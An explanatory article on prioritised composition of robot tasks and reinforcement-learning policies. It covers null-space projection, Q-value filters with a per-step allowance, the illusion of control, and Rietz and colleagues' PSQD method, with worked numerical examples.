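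A projector handles tasks of the form "x must move at exactly this speed", but avoidance is usually a limit, such as staying at least 10 cm from the wall. Later methods therefore replace the formula with a quadratic program, which minimises a sum of squares subject to linear constraints. Each constraint gets a **slack variable**, the amount by which the robot may miss it. The solver finds the smallest possible slack for the top level, fixes it, and then solves the next level. This gives the same nested sets as lexicographic order, except that they contain joint velocities at one moment instead of policies. De Luca shows the humanoid robot HRP-2 using this method to avoid an obstacle, look at an object and reach for it, in any order of priority, while keeping its balance.

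### Searching for a policy in the spare motion

In all of this, people write the controllers by hand. In *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces* (2018), Lundell, Krug and colleagues let the robot learn the lowest-priority task in the stack. Their robot tries random variations of a reaching movement and shifts towards those that earn more reward. Collision avoidance has a higher priority, so the solver removes any part of a variation that would cause a collision. Two of the colleagues, Erik Schaffernicht and Todor Stoyanov, later co-wrote the 2022 paper on prioritised composition.

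In simulation, a seven-joint arm had to reach a point near an obstacle. Without the avoidance task, it collided during training in four of ten trials. With the task, it had no collisions in ten trials of up to 300 attempts each. But the arm didn't learn to reach the point in any of those twenty trials. It learned to do so only when Lundell and colleagues added another high-priority task that kept the hand on a plane containing the target, and it then succeeded in all ten trials. The added task cut the number of parameters to learn from 747 to 98. They also used much less random variation in that experiment, so the smaller search space may not fully explain the success. A real robot arm, with still more of its movement fixed in advance, learned to grasp a box after about 16 attempts and an oddly shaped toy after 39.

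Lundell and colleagues say that exploration cannot violate the avoidance task "by definition". This is true if the robot knows where the obstacles are and some collision-free motion exists. If no such motion exists, their solver uses the slack to return the motion that violates the constraint least.

*Null Space Based Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Safety Constraints* (2021) combines the same kind of hierarchy with reinforcement learning in continuous action spaces. The policy acts only in the null space of higher-ranked constraints such as joint limits and obstacle avoidance, and the constraints change between phases of the movement to guide exploration. The method adds a penalty for violating the constraints, which speeds up learning, according to the paper. Presumably the penalty trains the policy not to output motions that the hierarchy would cancel. The tests used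 simulated redundant robots.

### Ranking learned tasks at run time

In both methods the high-priority tasks are still hand-written. Notomista (2023), in *Prioritized Stacks of Learned Multi-Robot Tasks*, ranks tasks that are all learned. For each task separately, a learning algorithm estimates V, the total cost the robots will still incur from a given state before they complete the task. V is a value function with its sign reversed, so it falls towards zero as the task nears completion.

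The ranking comes in only at run time. At every step of the control loop, a solver chooses the command u and one slack s for each task to minimise

|u|² + κ|s|²,

where κ fixes how much slack costs. For each task, V must fall at a set rate, less that task's slack. Notomista chooses the rate so that, with one task and no slack, the smallest command that meets the constraint is the optimal one for that task. Further constraints encode the priorities: the first task's slack may be at most l times the second's, with l much smaller than 1.

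For example, consider a robot on a line whose first task requires it to move right at speed 1 and whose second requires it to move left at speed 1. If u is its speed to the right, the slacks are 1 − u and 1 + u. Without the priority constraint, the solver chooses u = 0 and the robot stands still. With the constraint, and with l = 0.01 and κ = 1, the robot moves right at a speed of 0.98.

This priority is less strict than the projector's. If the second task required a speed of 100 to the left, its slack would be about 100, the first task could have a slack of 1, and the robot would stand still again. The first task's protection therefore depends on how much the second task requires, and thus on the scale of the second task's costs. A fixed weight has the same weakness in a more severe form.

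Notomista proves that the values V settle into the proportions the ranking specifies. The proof assumes that every constraint holds with equality, that costs are always positive, and that the robot does not move when the command is zero, which rules out robots with appreciable momentum. If the robot physically cannot satisfy the ranking, the solver still returns a command, but Notomista warns that performance may then degrade even on high-priority tasks.

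The test used six simulated robots and four tasks: forming a hexagon, and bringing robots 1, 2 and 3 to separate goals. For the first 15 seconds the goals ranked above the hexagon, so the three robots drove to their goals and the formation broke up. Then the hexagon ranked first, and the robots formed it away from the goals. In the last 15 seconds the hexagon stayed first and robot 1's goal came second, and the whole formation moved until robot 1 reached its goal. Robots 2 and 3 did not reach theirs, because a hexagon of fixed size generally cannot have two corners at arbitrary points. The run shows that learned tasks can be reordered without retraining or stopping the robots. It did not compare the method with another, so it doesn't show how much performance the ranking gains or loses.

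### What the method needs to know

Notomista's method learns the values, but the solver still needs equations for how each command changes the robots' state. Null-space projection also needs a matrix, the Jacobian, which engineers can calculate for a factory arm from the lengths of its links. They have no such matrix for a robot that learns from camera images or whose first task is to keep a customer satisfied.

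The method also needs commands that can be added and scaled. Joint velocities qualify, but board-game moves don't, because half of one move can't be combined with half of another. Motor torques qualify too, but the projection must account for the masses they move. Suppose the two slides from the earlier example move independent masses of 1 and 3, and x is still the sum of their positions. Applying the projected command (0.5, −0.5) as forces accelerates the masses by 0.5 and −0.17, so x moves. Jia derives the projector needed here, which converts a force of (1, 0) into (0.25, −0.75) and so gives accelerations of 0.25 and −0.25.

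The guarantee is exact only for an instant. Suppose the first task is to stay on a circle of radius 1 m, and the robot moves along the tangent in 10 cm steps. Each step is in the null space but takes the robot slightly farther from the centre, and after 100 steps it is 1.41 m away. De Luca lists this linearisation error among the reasons to keep measuring the task error and add a correction to the first task's command.

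### Stuck inside the U

A more serious limit is that the controller calculates each command from the current situation alone. Rietz and colleagues illustrate this with the U-shaped obstacle. The goal lies beyond the closed end of the U, and the robot drives straight towards it until it reaches the inner wall. There, the goal-reaching command points straight at the obstacle. Avoidance removes the forward part of this command, and there is no sideways part, so the robot stops. Because nothing has changed, the controller keeps calculating the same command and the robot stays there for good. To get out, it would have to back away from the goal, which the second task's controller never commands.

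Null-space control keeps the first task safe throughout, but it guarantees nothing more. De Luca notes that one could instead optimise the whole trajectory in advance, but this calculation is much harder, and a robot cannot do it while moving. Rietz and colleagues point out that the remaining option within null-space control is to write a better second controller by hand. A robot that learns can instead retrain its controller for the second task.

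Choosing joint velocities only for the present moment can also cause harm that no task in the stack covers. De Luca describes a seven-joint arm that repeatedly moved its hand around a closed path near a person, always using the smallest joint velocities that kept the hand on the path. The hand returned to its starting point after each cycle but the joints did not, and on the third cycle one of the arm's links collided unexpectedly.

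### From a null space to a Q-function

Rietz and colleagues keep the idea that the second task should affect only the choices the first leaves open, but they replace the null space with the set of allowed actions. This requires no Jacobian, because Q1 assigns a value to every action, and it works for board-game moves as well as joint velocities.

A Q-function also accounts for the later consequences of an action, which a Jacobian does not, so Q1 can be used to rule out the step onto the ice before the robot starts to slide. Q1 covers only the first task, though. If the second task's Q-function comes from a world without obstacles, the robot still gets stuck inside the U.

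The projector itself does not carry over. A null space is flat, so the sum or average of two motions in it is also in it. Allowed actions need not have this property: with an obstacle straight ahead, steering left and steering right may both be allowed, while their average is a collision. The combined policy therefore has to choose among the allowed actions instead of adding a correction to the first task's command. (Training gradients can be added, and *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* applies a null-space projection to those of language models.)

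With a correct Jacobian, the projected command has no immediate effect on the first task, whatever the second task's command is. A filter based on a learned Q1 also loses this exactness, because it is only as reliable as the estimate of Q1.

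## Deciding which actions the first task can spare

The filter compares each action with the best one in the same state. Under the rule that Rietz and colleagues adopted in 2023, the first task allows action a in state s if

max Q1(s, ·) − Q1(s, a) ≤ ε,

where the maximum runs over every action available in s. The left-hand side is the action's shortfall: the first-task return that the robot gives up by taking a now and doing its best for the first task afterwards. The **per-step allowance** ε is the largest shortfall the designer accepts in any one state.

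Suppose the robot stands close to the wall on a slippery floor. As before, hitting the wall has a reward of −10 and ends the run, and γ is 0.9. If the robot goes left, it has a 1 per cent risk of skidding straight into the wall. If it goes right, where the floor is wet, the risk is 10 per cent. If it moves diagonally, it goes onto ice and will slide into the wall two moves later.

| Move | Q1 | Shortfall | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 9 |
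|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back away | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Left | −0.1 | 0.1 | no | yes | yes |
| Right, over the wet floor | −1 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Diagonally, onto the ice | −8.1 | 8.1 | no | no | yes |
| Straight into the wall | −10 | 10 | no | no | no |

With ε = 0, the second task has no influence on the robot's move. With ε = 0.5, which is 5 per cent of the collision penalty, the robot may accept up to a 5 per cent risk of an immediate collision, so the second task can determine whether it backs away or goes left. With ε = 9, the robot may not drive into the wall but may step onto the ice. Both moves make a collision certain, but the collision on the ice comes later and is discounted more. Even with ε = 0.5, the robot may make a move that guarantees a collision 30 moves later, because discounting reduces the shortfall to 0.42.

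In the open, all five moves have a value of 0, so the first task's filter allows them all at any ε. With learned values, ε must be above 0 even there. If the estimates for two equally good directions are 0.01 and 0.02, a filter with ε = 0 forbids one of them because of estimation error alone.

Estimation errors can also cause bad moves to be allowed. If each estimate may be off by 0.3 in either direction, a move that passes at ε = 0.5 may have a true shortfall as large as 1.1, so the robot might still cross the wet floor.

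### The first proposal: a weight built from slopes

Rietz and colleagues had already defined the allowed actions in words in 2022, as those that cost the first task at most ε in return. But the formula they printed runs the wrong way:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(s)) ≤ ε,

where π is the first task's policy. A worse action makes the left-hand side negative, so it always passes. Driving into the wall gives −10 − 0 = −10, which is below any allowance. The formula could exclude only actions that beat the policy's own choice by more than ε, and if the policy is optimal there are none. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, and the 2023 paper has the subtraction the right way round.

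The method in the 2022 paper doesn't calculate shortfalls. It multiplies Q2 by a weight w(s, a) before adding it to Q1, and derives the weight from the shape of Q1 around the action. At the top of a hill the slope is zero and the ground curves downwards in every direction. So if Q1 has zero slope and negative curvature at some action, that action is better than its neighbours. When an action consists of several numbers, such as joint commands, the slope becomes a gradient J and the curvature becomes a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H. The weight is

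w(s, a) = κ(‖J‖, 0) · F(‖H‖),

where the double bars denote a norm, a measure of size. The first factor is a squared-exponential kernel, κ = σ² exp(−‖J‖²/2l²). It is largest where the slope is zero, and l sets how fast it falls off. The second is the Fermi-Dirac function, which physicists use for the probability that an electron occupies an energy level. With the physical constants absorbed into T, it is

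F(x) = 1 / (exp((x − μ)/T) + 1).

This is a smooth step, close to 1 for x well below μ and close to 0 for x well above it.

Suppose the action is a steering angle a and Q1 = −a². The best angle is then 0, the slope is −2a and the curvature is −2 everywhere. With σ = l = 1, μ = 0 and T = 0.5, the kernel is 1 at a = 0, 0.61 at a = 0.5 and 0.14 at a = 1. If F receives the curvature itself, F(−2) is 0.98, and the weight falls from 0.98 at the best angle to 0.13 at a = 1. The second task then influences the choice of action near the best angle and has little influence elsewhere, as Rietz and colleagues intended.

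But the formula passes the norm of the Hessian to F, and a norm can't be negative. F(2) is 0.02, so the second task has almost no influence even at the best angle. Raising μ to 4 brings the weight back to 0.98, but then the weight no longer distinguishes maxima of Q1 from minima. If Q1 were +a², the angle 0 would be worse than any nearby angle and would still get a weight of 0.98. Using the Hessian's largest eigenvalue instead could fix this, because it is negative only if Q1 curves downwards in every direction.

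Other faults are harder to repair because they come from relying on derivatives at all. Suppose the wall has a wide gap on the left, where Q1 is 0, and a narrow one on the right, where the robot usually scrapes the sides and Q1 is −6. Steering slightly to either side of the narrow gap is worse still, so steering into it is a local maximum and gets a high weight. The robot then goes through the narrow gap if Q2 is more than about 6 higher there than at the wide gap. A local maximum can therefore be a bad action. Rietz and colleagues do not account for this when they argue that even a second task with the reward −r1 could not make the robot violate the first task's constraint, because the weight removes the second task's influence far from local maxima.

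Flat regions are a worse problem. In the open, Q1 is 0 in every direction. In front of a broad wall, Q1 is −10 across the whole range of steering angles that lead to a collision. The slope and curvature are zero in both cases, so the weight is the same in both whatever the parameters, although it should be close to 1 in the open and close to 0 in front of the wall.

Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters need tuning for each task and that doing this by hand "might be brittle". They leave open how to tune them automatically to match a chosen ε. The 2022 paper reports no experiments, only a plan to present first results at a workshop, so it doesn't show how often these faults would matter in practice.

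### A yes-or-no test

The 2023 paper drops the derivatives and uses the shortfall test to set the yes-or-no indicator c in its combined reward. At ε = 0.5, the narrow gap fails the test because its shortfall is 6, while every direction in the open passes. The angles that lead into the broad wall fail if another direction is safe. If every direction leads to an equally bad collision, they all pass, which is reasonable because the choice makes no difference to the first task's return.

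The indicator also works when Q1 has no derivatives, as with board-game moves. Its drawback is an abrupt cutoff, which allows a shortfall of 0.49 without penalty but rules out one of 0.51. The second task may therefore use up almost the whole allowance for a tiny gain.

With five moves, one can test each action in turn, but the possible actions of an arm with nine joint commands cannot be listed. Rietz and colleagues therefore draw candidate actions from the policies they have already learned. A maximum-entropy policy for the first task favours actions with high Q1, so many of its samples should pass. The method discards those that fail and chooses among the others with probabilities proportional to exp(Q2). One can also estimate the maximum of Q1 from samples, but if they miss the best action, the estimate is too low and the filter accepts actions it should reject. If the best sampled action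 has a value of −0.3 and the true best is 0, a filter with ε = 0.5 accepts shortfalls of up to 0.8.

With more than two ranked tasks, every task except the lowest-ranked has its own allowance and its own set of allowed actions, and the robot may take only actions that are in all of these sets. In one simulation, Rietz and colleagues ranked obstacle avoidance first and tried two other tasks in both orders: reaching the top of the map and reaching its right-hand side. Starting near the bottom left, the robot went up and then right when reaching the top ranked second, and right and then up when reaching the right-hand side ranked second. At the start, the second-ranked task's filter allowed only moves in that task's direction.

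These sets may not overlap. Suppose the moves left, up and right have values of 1, 0 and −1 for the first task and −1, 0 and 1 for the second, and both allowances are 0.5. The first task's set then contains only left and the second's only right, so no action is left for a third task. This can happen because each maximum is taken over all actions, including those that a higher-priority task has ruled out. Rietz and colleagues avoid it by retraining the second task under the first task's limits before they calculate the second task's allowed set. The retrained values are −∞ for forbidden actions, so the second task's best action always lies inside the first task's set. Without retraining, the filter does not guarantee this for three or more tasks.

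### Filters for a short list of actions

Researchers used filters of this kind long before prioritised composition, for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári proposed an early one with absolute thresholds in 1998. Each task has a threshold τ, and the agent treats every value above τ as equal to τ (Li and Czarnecki, 2018, *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*). With τ = −0.5, backing away and going left in the example both count as −0.5, so the agent uses the second task to choose between them.

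This absolute threshold gives the same answer as a relative allowance of ε = 0.5 because the best move has a value of 0. The two rules differ when the best move is bad. If the best value is −3, no move reaches the threshold, and the agent has to take the best one. The relative allowance would still let it choose a move with a value of −3.5. Absolute thresholds are therefore stricter in dangerous states, which is an advantage if the first task is safety.

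Li and Czarnecki nevertheless replaced them, mainly because they make learning unreliable. The 1998 method clips values at τ during training, which introduces a bias. Suppose τ is −0.1 and an action is equally likely to lead to an outcome worth 0 or −0.2. Its average of −0.1 just meets the threshold. But an agent that learns from one outcome at a time clips the 0 to −0.1 before averaging and gets −0.15, so the action falls below the threshold.

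Clipping also leaves little margin for error. With τ = −0.1 and γ = 0.99, a safe action keeps its correct value only if the estimate for the next state is at most about 0.001 too low. Li and Czarnecki add that neural networks often learn very inaccurate values, so a fixed threshold may not have the effect the designer intended. If the network underestimates every action by the same amount, all of them may fall below an absolute threshold, even though each action's shortfall from the best one is unchanged.

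Their own filter therefore leaves the values unclipped and keeps every action whose value is within a fixed distance of the highest. It goes through the tasks in order and takes each maximum only over the actions that remain. The best remaining action always passes, so the set can't become empty. In the left-up-right example, only left remains after the first task, so it is also the best remaining action for the second task and passes again.

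Li and Czarnecki used the filter to drive a simulated car, which chose among nine actions for speed and lane changes. They applied a hand-written rule against impossible lane changes first, then a learned safety task, a learned task for traffic rules, and a hand-written preference for speed and comfort. Each task passes only a list of acceptable actions to the next, so the list can come from a neural network or a few lines of code. The filter can also restrict exploration, so that while the car experiments with right of way, it picks random actions only from those the safety task accepts.

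The filtered car collided in 10.9 per cent of 1,000 random test episodes at an intersection, compared with 32.9 per cent for a car trained on a weighted sum of similar rewards. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights but found none significantly better. The filter may not explain the whole difference, because the filtered car also had separate, simpler learning problems to solve. With the same kind of filter, changing the safety network to assess each surrounding vehicle separately reduced collisions further, to 3.6 per cent, so much of the remaining risk evidently came from errors in the learned safety values.

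Skalse and colleagues built the relative filter into a general learning algorithm. At each step their agent starts with all actions, keeps those whose first-task value is within a tolerance of the best, repeats this for each lower task among the survivors, and picks at random from what is left. Occasionally it ignores the filter and takes a completely random action in order to explore, so it doesn't protect the first task during training. (They describe the 1998 algorithm as a special case of their own with a tolerance of zero, without mentioning its thresholds.)

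In Skalse and colleagues' theorem about strict lexicographic order, the tolerance exists only to absorb estimation errors. It must be positive, and its upper limit is the smallest difference between any two action values. Read literally, this rules out ties, because two equally good actions differ by zero. Ties are the only case in which strict order gives the second task a choice, so the condition presumably refers to the smallest nonzero difference. In practice, Skalse and colleagues suggest reducing the tolerance very slowly. If it shrinks faster than the estimates improve, the agent may permanently discard an action that is as good as the best.

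### Filters in planning

When a planner knows the probabilities of all outcomes, it can calculate Q1 instead of learning it, so the filter no longer has to allow for estimation errors. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev et al., 2025) uses this filter to plan routes. The first objective is to minimise the largest single-step cost, and the second can be to minimise the total cost. Because lower costs are better, the planner keeps the actions whose Q1 is within ε of the minimum.

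If the first objective depends only on the highest-cost step, it leaves many actions open to the second. Once a robot has taken a step that costs 30, further steps that cost 30 or less make no difference to the first objective. The planner must therefore record the highest cost so far as part of the state. If it optimises only the worst step, it may also send the robot round in circles for ever to avoid one high-cost step, so Zhang and colleagues limit the number of steps and penalise failure to arrive.

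In their grid, the robot had to pass through one of two gateways, with costs of 90 and 30, while most other cells cost 20. It took the gateway with cost 30, both when the planner minimised only the cost of the worst step and when it also minimised total cost and followed rules about which cells to visit. They don't report the ε they used. Without the random slips in the robot's movement, any ε below 60 would rule out the gateway with cost 90 for a robot that had not yet incurred a cost above 30 on any step.

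The order of the tasks can vary from state to state. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) gives the example of a car whose top priority is pedestrian safety in busy urban areas, travel time on a highway, and avoiding uneven surfaces in a construction zone. The planner computes a policy for each order as if that order applied everywhere. It then combines the policies by using, in each state, the policy for the order that applies there.

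The combined policy can trap the car in a loop. For example, the highway policy may send the car through a construction zone because that route is quickest, while the construction policy sends it back to the highway because the surface is smoother. Each policy follows its own priority order, but the car never arrives. Rustagi and colleagues therefore check whether the goal is reachable from every state. If it isn't, they recompute the policies for the less important contexts while holding the more important ones fixed, and recompute those for more important contexts only if the problem persists.

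In three simulated domains, the combined policy reached the goal in 88, 83 and 95 per cent of trials without this repair, and in all trials with it. When the planner had to infer from demonstrations which order applied where, the success rates with the repair were 97, 96 and 63 per cent. The repair can work only if some policy reaches the goal from everywhere under the given ranking of contexts, and there may be no such policy if the planner infers the contexts wrongly.

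### Choosing the allowance

The main practical difficulty is that ε is in the units of Q1, so, like δ, it has to change with the scale of r1. The right value also depends on the discount factor. A move that makes a collision certain 20 moves later has a shortfall of 1.2 when γ = 0.9 and 8.2 when γ = 0.99, so an allowance of 2 permits the move only with the lower discount factor. A value of ε that worked for one robot is therefore little help in choosing one for another.

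In the method of Rietz and colleagues, Q1 also includes the entropy of later steps. Suppose one move leads to a place with five equally good directions and another leads to a corridor with only one safe direction, and the prospects after that are the same. A careful robot risks no collision with either move. But with a temperature of 1 and γ = 0.9, the move into the corridor has a shortfall of about 1.4, so a filter with ε = 1 forbids it, even if the goal is at the other end.

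Searching for ε by trial and error can take many training runs. Changing ε changes the allowed actions, so a second-task value function retrained for the old set may not suit the new one and may need retraining again. With four ranked tasks there are three allowances to set, and trying five values for each gives 125 combinations.

Rietz and colleagues accept that a suitable ε may be hard to estimate and depends on the rewards, the task and the user's preferences. They suggest that the designer inspect Q1 before training anything else, checking the action values in a few key states and setting ε to exclude the undesired actions. In the slippery-floor example, someone who accepts the wet floor but not the ice can choose any ε from 1 up to just below 8.1. If there are too many actions to list, a sample of them gives the approximate maximum, minimum and percentiles of Q1.

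Inspecting the values works well for tasks like avoidance, where a large penalty separates collisions from everything else. In the paper's navigation task, intermediate values of ε prevented collisions and still let the robot make progress towards the goal. Inspection helps less if the first task is to save energy or move smoothly, since the values may then decline gradually with no obvious cutoff. The designer also has to think of the right states to inspect, and will miss any error in Q1 at a state nobody checked. With several ranked tasks, the designer can set the second task's allowance only after retraining that task, because its values change under the first task's limits.

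Li and Czarnecki trained the safety task with a guessed allowance of 0.2, where a collision carried a penalty of 1, and then fine-tuned the allowance by hand on the training scenarios before testing.

Skalse and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance as a proportion of the best action's value, so that it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. In their experiments the proportion still varied with the problem, from 0.1 to 5 per cent. A proportional tolerance also works badly when the first task consists only of penalties. In the open, the best value is 0, so the tolerance is 0 and even the smallest estimation error can remove a harmless action. Where the best value is −8, a proportion of 5 per cent gives a tolerance of 0.4, so the robot has more freedom to depart from the best action as the danger increases.

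Their general formulation also allows a different tolerance in each state, so a designer could set a small one near people and a larger one elsewhere, though this takes more work than choosing a single number. In either case, ε limits only the loss from one decision, so a robot that loses up to ε at every step can lose far more than ε over a whole run.

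## Combining two learned value functions and retraining the second

After the filter removes the forbidden actions, the combined policy needs a second-task value for each remaining action. The robot already has a Q2 from learning the goal-reaching task separately. But that Q2 estimates the return when every later action is also chosen for the second task alone, whereas the combined policy can choose only from the actions the filter allows.

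### Values that assume control

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this problem for an agent that maximises the sum of several rewards. The agent has a separate learner for each reward. Each learner reports a Q-value for every possible action to a central arbiter, which adds up the Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. This is better than having each learner recommend a single action. Suppose one learner values north at 10, north-east at 9 and east at 0, while another values east at 10, north-east at 9 and north at 0. North-east is best, with a total of 18 against 10 for each of the others, but the arbiter could not work this out from the recommendations "north" and "east".

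Whether the totals are right depends on how the learners learn. In ordinary Q-learning, a learner moves its estimate for an action towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. This assumes that the agent will take the learner's own favourite action next. In a related algorithm called Sarsa, the learner uses Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the arbiter actually takes.

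For example, suppose a robot stands between two doors, each one step away, and can leave by either door or wait. One learner gets a reward of 1 if the robot leaves by the left door, the other gets 1 if it leaves by the right door, and leaving ends the run. With γ = 0.9, the two learners' values for going left add up to 1 + 0 = 1, and the total for going right is also 1. But if the learners use Q-learning, each has a value of 0.9 for waiting, because Q-learning calculates that value as if the robot will go through that learner's door on the next move. The total for waiting is 1.8, so the robot waits. The totals are the same at every step, so it waits for ever and earns nothing.

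Rietz and colleagues call this error the illusion of control, a term they take from Russell and Zimdars. Sarsa corrects it because the learned value of waiting falls towards 0 as long as the robot keeps waiting, until going through a door looks better. Russell and Zimdars show that the agent reaches the best policy for the sum of the rewards with Sarsa learners, but not with separate Q-learners.

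Even with Sarsa, the best policy for a sum can still give up return on the first task. Sarsa also has to learn from the arbiter's own behaviour, so it can't directly use recordings from when the robot was learning the second task alone.

### One policy from two value functions

Rietz and colleagues' 2023 method, prioritised soft Q-decomposition (PSQD), keeps the arbiter but changes what the first task contributes. It first trains each task separately with soft Q-learning. For each task, this produces a Q-function, a sampling network that turns random numbers into actions with roughly the right probabilities, and a store of the state, action, reward and next state from each recorded step.

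The method then computes the indicator c1 from Q1 and the per-step allowance, and forms

Q(s, a) = ln c1(s, a) + Q2(s, a).

As in the combined reward, the logarithm is 0 for an allowed action and −∞ for a forbidden one, so the policy is

π(a|s) ∝ c1(s, a) · exp(Q2(s, a)).

The two tasks need no further training for this, so the result is a zero-shot combination.

To act, the robot draws candidate actions from the sampling networks of both tasks and rejects the forbidden ones. It then uses importance sampling to choose among the rest, weighting each candidate by exp(Q2) divided by the probability of proposing it. This corrects for how often the networks propose each action. If they proposed left twice as often as right and Q2 were the same for both, picking a remaining candidate at random would send the robot left twice as often.

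### Safe but stuck under the arch

Rietz and colleagues tested the zero-shot policy on a 20-by-20 map, with moves of length 1. The obstacle is an arch, open at the bottom, and the goal is a strip along the top of the map. The avoidance reward is −10 for a collision, plus a penalty of up to 1 for being close to the obstacle. The goal-reaching reward is −5 for every step outside the strip. The obstacle isn't solid, so the robot can drive through it but incurs the penalty.

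The zero-shot policy never collided, even though the two tasks had been trained separately. But from some starting positions in the middle of the map, it drove up into the arch and stayed there.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the robot is just under the roof of the arch, three moves below the goal strip if it could go straight through. With γ = 0.9, its position has a value of −5 − 4.5 − 4.05 ≈ −13.6 under Q2. The entrance to the arch, three moves further down, has a value of −23.4. The filter forbids driving into the roof, but Q2's values still come from a task in which that was the best move. Under those values, moving sideways beneath the roof keeps the robot three moves from the goal, while backing away leaves it four moves from the goal.

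The policy is stochastic, so the robot sometimes backs away. At a temperature of 1, and if we ignore the entropy of later steps, a step back is about 4 per cent as likely as a step sideways. After a step back, the robot's most likely move is up again. It would need several steps back in a row to escape.

This is another example of the illusion of control. Q2 overvalues the space under the roof because its values are calculated as if the robot will be free to drive through.

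### Retraining under the first task's limits

Rietz and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in 2022, which was to hold Q1 fixed and keep training the second task on allowed actions only. The 2023 method does this by changing one term of the soft Q-learning update. It replaces each value by

Q2(s, a) ← r2(s, a) + γ E[ log ∫ exp(Q2(s′, a′)) da′ ],

where E averages over the possible next states s′. The logarithm of the integral acts as a soft maximum: it is close to the highest value in s′ and somewhat higher if there are many good actions. In ordinary soft Q-learning the integral covers every action. Here it covers only the actions that the first task allows in s′. This is **adaptation**.

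Under the roof, the update no longer includes the move into the obstacle. If we use an ordinary maximum for simplicity, the best remaining move is sideways, to a place with the same value, so the first update gives −5 + 0.9 × (−13.6) = −17.2. The next gives −20.5 and the one after that −23.4. The value keeps falling until going back down and round the outside is better. If that route takes 12 moves from under the roof and 9 from the entrance, the values settle at −35.9 under the roof and −30.6 at the entrance. The entrance now has the higher value, so the robot drives out, and a robot that starts outside gains nothing by going in.

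Like Q-learning, the update still assumes that the agent will choose the next action by its value for the second task. This is now correct, because with two tasks the agent does use that value to choose among the allowed actions. The method can therefore learn from steps recorded under another policy, unlike Sarsa.

Rietz and colleagues define the constraint using first-task values under the combined policy, but their algorithm starts adapting with the second task's value function and leaves Q1 as it was after separate training. Q1 therefore still estimates the return from acting as well as possible for avoidance from the next step on, when in fact the robot will choose among the allowed actions according to the second task. With ε = 0 and exact values this makes no difference, since every allowed action is equally good for the first task. With a larger ε, Q1 can overstate the first-task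 return the robot will earn.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Rietz and colleagues prove that repeating the restricted update from any starting point makes the values converge to those of the best combined policy, which has the highest second-task return plus entropy among policies that take only allowed actions. The theorem doesn't bound the first-task return.

The proof uses a standard argument. Suppose two tables of values differ by at most x. A soft maximum can't increase the difference, and multiplying by γ reduces it, so the tables differ by at most γx after every entry is updated once. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 50 falls below 0.3 after 50 such updates.

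One step of the published derivation wrongly splits the logarithm of a sum over allowed and forbidden actions into a sum of two logarithms. The forbidden actions contribute zero, so their logarithm is −∞, which would make every state's value −∞. The conclusion still holds, because without the split the forbidden actions only add zero inside the logarithm.

The theorem assumes a finite set of actions, and the argument also requires an exact table of values, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. The set of allowed actions must stay the same, which is why Q1 has to be fixed before Q2 is adapted. A robot with continuous movements meets few of these conditions. Its Q2 is a neural network, which can't store an exact value for every state and action, and the integral over actions is estimated from samples. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether adaptation works on such a robot.

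The theorem also implies that the starting values don't affect the final result, so one could in principle skip training the second task separately and learn it under the first task's limits from the beginning. Separate training is still useful because it provides a zero-shot policy to start from and recordings to learn from.

### Learning from old recordings

The robot can adapt online by trying allowed actions and recording what happens. Because it explores only within the allowed set, it can learn the way around the obstacle without colliding.

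PSQD can also adapt offline, using only the recordings from separate training. Many of these recordings include actions that the first task forbids, such as driving up through the roof. PSQD checks every recorded action against c1 and discards the steps whose actions are forbidden. The combined policy could have taken any of the remaining steps.

This works only if the remaining records cover the places and actions the robot needs. A robot that always drove straight to the top would have few records of backing out of an arch. Maximum-entropy training helps because it makes the robot try a wider range of actions. The environment must also respond to the remaining actions as it did when the robot recorded them. If the floor has since iced over, the old records give the wrong next states, and filtering by c1 doesn't remove those records.

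Rietz and colleagues compared the zero-shot, offline-adapted and online-adapted policies with a path planner that searches for a collision-free route by growing a tree of random moves. Both adapted policies did about as well as the planner, but the zero-shot policy had a considerably lower average return because it sometimes got stuck.

This is good evidence that the restricted update solves the problem of the arch, but weaker evidence for offline adaptation in general. The robot's state here is just two coordinates, so a modest number of recordings can cover the whole map. Recordings of a robot arm with many joints cover a much smaller part of its possible positions, and may include hardly any steps from the region the robot now has to pass through.

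### Tasks that are exact opposites

Tasks are hardest to combine by any method when r2 = −r1, because everything that helps one task harms the other. Rietz and colleagues use three tasks that reward moving left, right and up, in that order of priority, and the left and right tasks are such a pair.

In principle, the first two of the three rewards cancel when added, so the robot should go up. But Q-functions learned separately for each task don't cancel in the same way, because of the illusion of control. Rietz and colleagues point out that the result then depends on reward scales, discount factors and estimation errors, and that the errors can be large because deep Q-learning tends to overestimate values.

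Even with priorities, the tasks' sets of allowed actions may still not overlap, as in the earlier example with left, up and right. A similar example with a fourth move shows what adaptation changes, if we ignore what happens after the first step.

| Move | Q1 (left) | Q2 learned alone (right) | Q2 after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Up and left | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
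| Right | −1 | 1 | −∞ |

With an allowance of 0.5 for each task, the first task permits "left" and "up and left". If the second task is learned alone, it permits only "right", so no move satisfies both tasks and none remains for the third. After adaptation, the second task's best move is "up and left", and "left" is only 0.3 worse, so both moves remain. The agent then takes "up and left", the better of the two for the third task.

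The same reasoning works for any number of tasks if they adapt in order of priority, because each task's best action is then one that all the tasks above it allow. If the third task adapted before the second, it might have no allowed actions to learn with.

In practice, the −∞ has to come from the filter, because a neural network can't output it. Adaptation also discards forbidden steps, so the network learns nothing about the value of forbidden actions and may overestimate it. When calculating the second task's allowed set, one therefore has to take the maximum only over actions that the first task permits.

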